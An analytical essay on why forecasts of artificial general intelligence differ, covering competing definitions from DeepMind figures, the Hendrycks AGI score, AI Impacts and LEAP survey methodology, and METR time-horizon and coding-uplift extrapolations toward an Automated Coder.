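Google DeepMind has at least three definitions of general AI. Legg compares AI with typical people, while Hassabis compares it with the whole range of human ability. A paper from the company compares it with *skilled* people. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd gives a sensible reason for that choice: employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random. The DeepMind paper calls AI "competent AGI" if it beats half of skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert AGI" if it beats 90% of them. The paper's 2025 update still placed AI one level below "competent", at "emerging AGI".

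### Which forecasts can be true together

In December 2025, Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 on Google DeepMind's podcast. In February 2026, Chen's group argued that AGI already existed. That spring, LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050. In October, Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years.

Chen's group and Legg could agree on every fact about today's AI and still disagree about whether it counts as general AI. Both use ordinary people as the standard, but Chen's group point out that no person can do everything, so they accept a system with gaps if it is flexible and competent across many fields. They consider three levels of evidence: conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, expert work such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems, and revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that the leading models had already reached the first two levels and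 that few humans reach the third.

An AI fails Legg's test if there is even one cognitive task that people can typically do and it can't. He would first give it thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and it would have to match that performance on all of them. A team with full access to the AI's inner workings would then spend a month or two looking for any other task it fails. In December 2025 he already had candidates, such as picking up the skills of a new job over time, or working out which of two cars in a picture is really bigger when one is further away. AGI can therefore exist by Chen's standard and be a year or more away by Legg's, even if the two agree on what AI can do.

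Legg and Hassabis founded DeepMind together, but their definitions are harder to reconcile. Legg distinguishes AGI from "full AGI", which could match the most extraordinary human feats, such as new theories in physics or great symphonies. Hassabis seems to mean much the same by "AGI" as Legg does by "full AGI". His test is to train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

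The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that in December 2025 Legg put minimal AGI roughly two years away and full AGI three to six years after that. That would mean full AGI between late 2030 and late 2033, while Hassabis's estimate of two to three years points to 2028 or 2029. Unless Legg has brought his dates forward, the two estimates for what looks like the same event are at least a year apart. That gap is small, given that earlier in 2026 Hassabis himself was saying three to five years.

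Most of the gap between Hassabis's forecast and LEAP's median of 2050 has to come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, rather than from their different definitions. For both forecasts to be right, AI with the full range of human abilities would have to exist for about twenty years while it was still worse than a good professional in some occupation, or more than five times as expensive. This could easily last a few years, but two decades is very hard to believe, since people could set such an AI to work on reducing its own cost and fixing its weaknesses.

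### Why 60% of a score is not 60% of the time

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure how close AI systems are to AGI with a single score. It covers ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of ability tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
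| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A simple extrapolation, which may not hold, puts AGI in early 2029. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5, which scored 30 points higher, 29 months later in August 2025. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another three and a half years.

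But 23 of those 43 points are for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, and GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 on any of the three. Extrapolating from those abilities alone would suggest that AI never reaches 100%. A single invention that let models keep learning from experience, though, might add most of the ten points for memory storage at once. The score shows which abilities are missing, but not how long each will take.

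The weighting of the scores is also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable and that the total can mislead. An AI could score 90% with no long-term memory, a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. If they had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both have scored zero.

Sources also disagree about what a test for general AI should measure. Developers often make up for a model's missing memory by giving it an enormous amount of text to work from at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and warn that people who mistake them for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* ("AGI Won't Actually Arrive the Way We Imagine"), a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, argues instead that testers should measure the whole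 system of model, memory and tools, because people also depend on writing, calculators and institutions.

The software used to run a model can make a large difference to its score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

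In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% figure is therefore more than a year old and doesn't measure the current distance from AGI, because it leaves out developments in 2026.

### Inside the cloud

Ord compares general AI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley but has no definite edge. The comparison is a good guide to that year. In Forethought's essay, hikers climbing the mountain first notice a faint haze, then can see only ten metres ahead, then nine, then eight. Ord thought it was already getting "a bit misty" in early 2026.

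After Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, some of its contractual rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, which OpenAI defines vaguely as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The vagueness did little harm while AGI was far away. By October 2025 it was a serious enough problem that, as 虎嗅网 recounts, the companies agreed to require an independent panel of experts to confirm any announcement of AGI. Confirmation would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

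In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stopped tying the terms of their agreement to AGI. Under the new agreement, the payments run until 2030 and Microsoft's licence until 2032, regardless of any judgement about AGI. The two companies chose fixed dates even though they probably had better information than anyone about how close OpenAI was to AGI.

When OpenAI released Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which made the chips that trained Astra, posted that "AGI has arrived". As AGI Society noted, neither gave a definition or a test. Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) then reported that OpenAI had said Astra crossed the threshold, a much firmer claim than Brockman's remark.

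Within days, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. This did not settle whether AGI existed, though a reader in 2015 would probably have expected such a result to do so. One reason is that the proposed proof came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra, while Astra formalised and verified it. A company's models may be able to do things together that none of them can do alone.

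The other reason is that an AI can have a very high level of ability without having a very wide range. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats level and range as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Solving a problem like Navier–Stokes is far beyond a typical person, but under Legg's definition an AI must be able to do *everything* a typical person can. Astra's results are uneven even on tests made for AI. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

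The experts Musser quotes disagree about AGI in ways that no theorem could settle. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, because a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, replies that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to take in the whole internet first. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, says that it does only what he could do himself, but faster.

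Ord avoids this problem by forecasting a more advanced milestone, such as AI making half of all people permanently unemployable. In 2026 that milestone was still far enough away that its vagueness mattered little.

### Has the bar moved?

Hours after Huang's post, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had co-written *A Definition of AGI*, but in answering Huang he used a different test, which requires an AI to complete at least eight of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the analyst firm Forrester, agreed that Huang's claim sounded like marketing but accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Forrester thinks several of the ten tasks are closer to superintelligence.

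The complaint is partly fair. Marcus didn't invent a new test to exclude Astra, but someone who has endorsed two standards should expect criticism if he applies the stricter one when a rival claims success. Huang, however, hadn't said which standard Astra was supposed to have met.

The longer history gives the charge more support. Musser writes that after each advance, from chess and Go to chatbots, the field redrew the boundary between people and machines to keep the two apart. The same happened with the Turing test. In March 2025 researchers at San Diego found that people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Few people took this as the arrival of AGI, and in January 2026 Ng proposed a new "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to test for artificial general intelligence*.

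The best reply is that the early tests were poor proxies. People expected that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, and then engineers built one that could do nothing else. It was reasonable to drop chess as a test then, because people had wanted to detect generality. Legg makes the same objection to newer proposals, such as requiring an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million, which a trading algorithm might do without being able to do anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues object in the same way to a definition that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, $100 billion in profit, because the iPhone has also earned billions without being generally intelligent.

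People could use this reply to excuse any amount of backtracking, so it matters whether they changed only the test or also the idea behind it. Legg has kept the same idea. In an earlier interview with Patel, he defined AGI as a machine capable of "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do", which is almost exactly his definition now. He can therefore keep the same standard while rejecting a test that a narrow machine might pass. The reply is a weaker defense for someone who used to require human-level ability and now requires something that hardly any human could do.

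Legg remarked that if people now want a bar for general AI so high that most humans wouldn't pass it, this only shows how much progress AI has made. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus replies that Legg is the one who moved the bar, by lowering it. He says this "drops the basketball rim from 10 feet to 7". He points out that humans are terrible at long multiplication, and says he wouldn't buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human.

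Legg is asking when machines will belong in the same category as human minds, while Marcus is asking when they will be as dependable as we expect machines to be. An AI could easily meet Legg's standard years before it met Marcus's. Legg expects the argument to fade as models become so capable in so many ways that people just call them AGI.

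## How survey wording moves the date

The best-known surveys of AI researchers have produced dates about 70 years apart for two nearly identical events. They did so even though everyone who answers a survey question reads the same written definition, which ought to prevent arguments like the one between Legg and Marcus. The date also depends on whether researchers give a year or a probability, and on how analysts combine the answers.

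### From answers to a date

The research group AI Impacts has run much the same survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, around 20,000 people according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and 2,778 took part.

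Grace and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to one of two questions about human-level AI. One group read about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other read about full automation of labor (FAOL), which exists when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what is feasible, not what employers adopt, so a hospital that prefers human surgeons would not delay either date.

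The form of the answer also varied. Half the researchers gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, used the raw data and published the median answers.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
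| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Each person's three answers are points on a curve of rising probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each set of points using the gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times, and then averaged the curves year by year. If one researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2047 and another gives it 90%, their average for 2047 is 50%. The survey's date is the year when the average of all the curves reaches 50%, which may not be a date any researcher would have chosen.

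### Tasks and occupations

These are the dates from the first three surveys.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with more than 1,000 researchers and published the report in September 2026. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the researchers' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, although OpenAI announced a solution to one the month the report came out.

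In all three surveys, researchers put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI, which is strange. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left. FAOL should therefore arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier.

Different researchers answered the two questions, so no one had to contradict themselves to produce this result. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so it is very unlikely that the sceptics ended up in the FAOL group by chance three times in a row. The gap also appears in the raw answers, so the curve-fitting didn't create it. Among researchers who gave years, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

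Inattention among respondents would explain messy answers better than it explains a gap in the same direction every time. Some answers look careless or facetious. The *mean* wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, which is only possible if somebody typed in an enormous number. But a few such answers hardly affect a median. AI Impacts reports that 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, and that an average of 96% answered each ordinary question they saw. Before the survey went out, its designers had test respondents talk through the questions aloud to learn how they understood them.

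A better explanation is that the two questions lead respondents to think of different things. Before the FAOL question, Grace and colleagues asked when machines could fully replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and asked respondents to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just spent a few minutes thinking about the jobs hardest to automate may well give a later date than someone who reads "every task" without specific examples in mind.

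Grace and colleagues consider other explanations for the gap. Respondents may include physical work when they picture an occupation but not when they picture a task, or they may shift from considering what machines could do to considering what employers would let machines do. The HLMI question also included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question did not. That difference could explain some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if respondents expected a very serious disruption.

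The answers about the last occupation count somewhat against the idea that physical work is the main reason for the gap. Computer and mathematical work was the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare had 56. Many AI researchers apparently thought that jobs rather like their own, which involve little physical work, would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They could find out more by asking about the same four occupations before the HLMI question and seeing whether its date changes.

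### A year or a probability

The form of the answer also matters a good deal. Among researchers who answered in years, the median estimate gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Among those who answered in probabilities, the median did not reach 50% until the 40-year mark.

The fitted curves show the same pattern. They reach 50% in 2040, 17 years away, for the researchers who gave years, and in 2057, 34 years away, for those who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two formats equally, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know which is more accurate. If they had used only one format, they could have published 2040 or 2057 with the same definition and the same pool of experts.

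The question format alone doesn't explain the fall from 2060 to 2047 between the last two surveys in the table. Both surveys used both formats, and even the later of the two 2023 dates was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined 2022 date. But someone comparing a survey that asked for years with one that asked for probabilities could easily mistake the difference in format for a change in opinion.

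Adamczewski finds the effect even for a concrete, familiar milestone, the full automation of retail salespeople's work. Half of the researchers who gave probabilities put the chance of this happening by 2073 at 90% or less, while more than 85% of those who gave years expected the chance to reach 90% before then.

The years offered in the question may act as a hint. A researcher who sees 10, 20 and 40 years might take them as the reasonable range and spread the probability across it, while one who has to supply a number of years has no such guide. This is a guess, but such hints would have little effect on people with firm opinions, and there are other signs that opinions here are not firm. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for HLMI moved by 13 years and the date for FAOL by 48. Most of the specific tasks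 were less than ten years away and so had less room to move, but 48 years is still a very large shift in one year.

Researchers also seem not to realise how much they disagree. In 2023, 44% thought their view of when HLMI would arrive differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% thought it differed a lot. Yet the middle 70% of researchers' estimates of the chance of HLMI within 20 years ran from 4% to 75%.

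### Even odds by 2047, or one in five by 2048?

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and recommends summarising them as a 20% chance by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103, that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible. The published HLMI estimate from the same survey is a 50% chance by 2047.

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
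| FAOL only, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL where the published figure is 2116, which makes no difference to the argument.)

His first change is to pool the two questions. He treats HLMI and FAOL as two descriptions of one event, and he worries that separate dates let people quote whichever they prefer. He finds that they have quoted the HLMI date far more often. AI Impacts' own announcement of the 2022 results, *2022 AI expert survey results*, gave the HLMI date in its opening summary and admitted to "biasedly" leaving out the answers about FAOL.

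Pooling makes selective quotation harder, but the resulting date, 2073, is for an event nobody asked the researchers about. If the two groups pictured different things, the pooled date is a compromise between two forecasts. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that the change is an improvement.

His second change is to take the median of the researchers' probabilities for each year instead of the mean. Suppose three researchers put the chance of an event by some year at 1%, 5% and 90%. The mean is 32%, because one enthusiast pulls it up, but the median is 5%. If their estimates for a much later year are 10%, 95% and 99%, one doubter pulls the mean down to 68%, while the median is 95%. A median curve therefore starts lower and finishes higher, which makes the experts as a group look more certain of the timing.

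This is why the pooled 80% date, 2103, is earlier than the 80% date for either question on its own. Pooling alone could not produce that result, because the average of the two sets of forecasts would reach 80% between 2110 and 2843. The later half of Adamczewski's summary therefore depends heavily on his choice of the median, and he rates his confidence in that choice as "very low". He chose the median for convenience, since it gives the same answer whether an analyst combines probabilities or years.

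The alternatives also have problems. Averaging the years doesn't work when someone has answered in the hundreds of thousands. Averaging the probabilities almost ignores the difference between a small chance and a tiny one. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%, and if the second expert says 0.1% instead, it only falls to about 5%. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which would fall from 3.2% to 1%. But many of the researchers' curves are nearly at 0% or 100% in any given year, and one such curve forces the combined result to 0% or 100%.

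An average describes the FAOL answers poorly because the researchers were so divided. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found that one large cluster of researchers put the probability close to 0% and another put it close to 100%. A 50% chance in the early 2100s is roughly where the two groups balance, and few people in either group would share that view.

He also replaced the gamma curves, which have only two adjustable parameters and so often can't pass through three points. One researcher gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. The more flexible replacement curves match every answer exactly, but the combined dates barely change.

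In the change he is most confident about, he keeps the dates as they are and shows how much the researchers disagree. The middle half of them gave chances between 1% and 60% for 2048, and between 25% and 100% for 2103. Those ranges make it hard to treat 2047, 2073 or 2116 as "what the experts think".

### The condition behind 2050

The LEAP panel's date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will eventually agree that AGI exists. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how likely this is to happen before 2100, and in which year they expect it if it does happen. The median expert gave an 80% chance. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

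These years apply only if AGI arrives this century. The second question instructs experts to suppose that it arrives before 2100, so an expert who thinks AGI will probably never exist can still answer 2050. The Institute's own heading omits this condition and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

Multiplying by 80% puts the condition back.

| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
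|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the experts' answers imply a 40% chance by 2050, not 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057. This estimate is rough because it assumes the chance rises steadily between the two dates and combines the medians of two separate answers. Calculating from each panelist's answers could give a somewhat different year.

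A headline can easily omit a condition from the questionnaire or misstate exactly what the panelists forecast. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a reader thanks the Institute for correcting an earlier report, which had presented forecasts of what panelists would say as forecasts of what would happen.

The conditional date of 2050 is close to the AI Impacts date of 2047 and to an older result. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that experts gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. These three results could easily be read as a consensus around the middle of the century.

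But the three dates are for different events. Müller and Bostrom used "high-level machine intelligence" to mean machines that can do *most* human professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts used the same name for machines that do *every* task better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly give the first, easier definition when they describe the AI Impacts results. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work. If experts had a settled view of how AI would develop, the dates should differ, with the easiest event first. They are nearly the same, which again suggests that the answers do not follow the definitions very closely.

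### The same question to different people

Who answers can matter as much as the wording. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked American adults and the staff of Anthropic, where the research was done, mostly the same questions (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). Of the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff.

Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* ("A Study of Differences in Expectations of AI Progress to 2030"), describes two polls on when AI could do eight kinds of work, from everyday emails to Nobel-level science, as well as a skilled professional, regardless of whether any company would use it. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel that people choose to join, and weighted the answers to match the population. Separately, 1,334 Anthropic employees answered an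 internal poll.

The 39% is a share of people, not a probability. If every American thought such a discovery 60% likely by 2030, nearly all of them might say they expected it, and the result would be close to 100%. The figure also leaves out people who answered "don't know", which 12% to 21% of the adults chose, depending on the question. If that many chose it here, only 31% to 34% of all the adults surveyed said yes. The staff did not have this option, though they could skip a question. None of this comes close to explaining the 52-point gap between the adults and the staff. When Morning Consult repeated the question with 7,613 adults in September, 44% said yes, which is still less than half of the staff's figure.

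This disagreement seems to be about the future of AI. Park reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. Sacher and colleagues also found that the groups reasoned alike about jobs: in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and by a similar amount. But only 5% of American workers thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with more than half of the staff.

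One explanation is experience. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. People whose own work has sped up fourfold may reasonably expect further gains. Another explanation is selection, since people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and have more reason to keep believing it once they work there. A single survey can't separate the two explanations, but knowing what the same employees expected before they were hired would help.

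Selection bias is a smaller worry for the AI Impacts surveys, but it still matters because only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. AI Impacts kept the invitation vague, paid people to respond and compared respondents with non-respondents. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date than 2047.

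LEAP's panelists, like the two groups in the Anthropic study, agree about the near future and disagree about later years. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the work takes a human expert. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave median answers between three and four hours for the end of 2026. Asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. All three groups had the same definition and the same recent results, so most of that nine-year spread must come from how fast they expect AI to improve.

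## How calculations reach years or centuries

The public's median answer of 2037 for eight-hour tasks implies that one doubling, from about four hours to eight, will take a decade, although recent doublings took about four months each. Probably few respondents worked this out. Anyone who calculates a date has to choose a rate, a scale or a list of steps, so a reader can find the assumption behind it.

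### Counting the doublings

Forecasters most often extend the trend in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives each AI six attempts at every task and fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The AI's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. METR also reports a 50% horizon.

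The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI spends on them. An AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The horizon is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks near that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

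To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster chooses the horizon that the milestone requires and counts the doublings still to come:

time left = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

Suppose that AI's 80% horizon is three hours now, and that an AI could replace programmers once its horizon reached one work-year, or 2,000 hours. That is 667 times longer, which takes 9.4 doublings.

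| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from three hours | At 4 months each | At 5.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | 38 months | 52 months |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 11.0 | 44 months | 60 months |

The doubling time matters most because it multiplies the number of doublings needed. Tripling the length of the required task adds only six to nine months, while lengthening the doubling time from 4 to 5.5 months adds more than a year. Under this method, a milestone is close if few doublings remain, even if the remaining gap in hours looks too large to close.

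METR added much longer tasks to its tests in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, starting from 40 hours, models would reach tasks that take a person a work-year after 5.6 doublings, or 20 months, in the summer of 2028. They would reach three work-years after 26 months.

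Faisal doesn't give the success rate behind the "work week", so these dates may not be comparable with the ones in the table. If the 80% horizon were a fifth as long, the forecast would be about eight months later. Even so, the figure is high enough to matter for planning. Sarma and colleagues suggested that long-timeline assumptions would need revising once AI could complete multiweek software projects by itself, and a two-week project is one doubling away from one week.

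These calculations all assume that the doubling time stays constant. METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and found that steady doubling fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. But a small change of pace is hard to see in past data and makes a large difference later. If the first doubling took four months and each one after it took 10% less time than the one before, the first row of the table would fall from 38 months to 25. If each took 10% more time, it would rise to 58. In the faster case, the horizon would also become infinite within 40 months, which is a reason not to take such a curve literally.

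### What an error in the starting point costs

The starting figure is much less certain than it looks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) wrote that one model's 50% horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, blamed a shortage of very long tasks, and for many of those tasks the time a human would need had been estimated, not measured. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it then had. Faisal reports that the human times in the new, longer suite are mostly estimates too.

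An error of this kind moves a forecast less than its size suggests. The top of Cotra's interval is 12 times the bottom, but that is only 3.6 doublings, or a little over a year at four months each. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move a forecast by five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, the reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

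Doublings may also not be equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. Difficulty hardly rose at all between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and part of the early progress on METR's chart was easier to achieve than it appeared. The relationship was close to regular for longer tasks, which gives more support for extending the trend from now on, but nobody can check whether it holds for tasks that take a person a year of work.

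The more serious problem is that the tasks may not resemble real work. METR gives three reasons why an AI with an eight-hour horizon could not automate every job. First, the people timed on the tasks were new to each project, like freelancers, and someone who knew the project might have needed far less time. Second, the tasks come mainly from computing. Third, most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

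METR added some work of that last kind in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Faisal adds that the best model was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. That is progress, but there are too few such tasks to calculate a doubling time.

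In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own research. Naam estimated the 80% horizon on this work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

A factor of 33 is only five doublings. Going from 16 minutes to a work-year takes 12.9 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would last until autumn 2030, about a year and a half later than the same models' METR-based horizons would suggest. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did, which would delay the date far more if it continued. If the horizon doubled only once a year, the same 12.9 doublings would take until late 2039.

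Four months is a short period for judging a growth rate, and an 80% horizon is hard to measure for real work. People sometimes give an AI a task that nobody could do, and if more than one task in five were like that at every length, there would be no 80% horizon. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. The objection weakens the comparison of minutes with hours more than it weakens the evidence of slow growth, unless staff had also begun giving the AI more tasks that nobody could do.

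### The Automated Coder, calculated twice

The AI Futures Project uses these inputs to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

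In the table above, these changes move the result from the bottom right cell to the top left, which is 22 months earlier. About 16 of those months come from the faster doubling, which was supported by data. The rest come from the lower requirement, which Kokotajlo adopted because a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Lifland, who settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

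By August the group had lost some confidence in this way of anchoring the forecast. Lifland and colleagues wrote that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. They added that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings should speed up, and that the answer can change the date enormously.

Their preferred replacement was "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A factor of 1 means no help, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

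time left = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's inputs were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The uplift above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. This is six months later than his overall median at the time. One likely reason is that the simple formula keeps the doubling time constant, while in the full model AI speeds up its own development.

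The required uplift is easier to agree on than the required time horizon. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the result by less than four months. The present uplift is harder to agree on. An experiment by METR had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. In an April survey, staff at Anthropic put their own uplift at about 4 on average. With the other inputs unchanged, a present uplift of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

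The survey of Anthropic staff also gives a faster trend, with reported values rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because one unusually strong model had come out ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who felt progress was slower. The formula is exact, but one of its most important inputs is a compromise between a staff survey and the intuitions of a few well-informed people.

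A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date, and the group called this agreement "somewhat encouraging". The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs.

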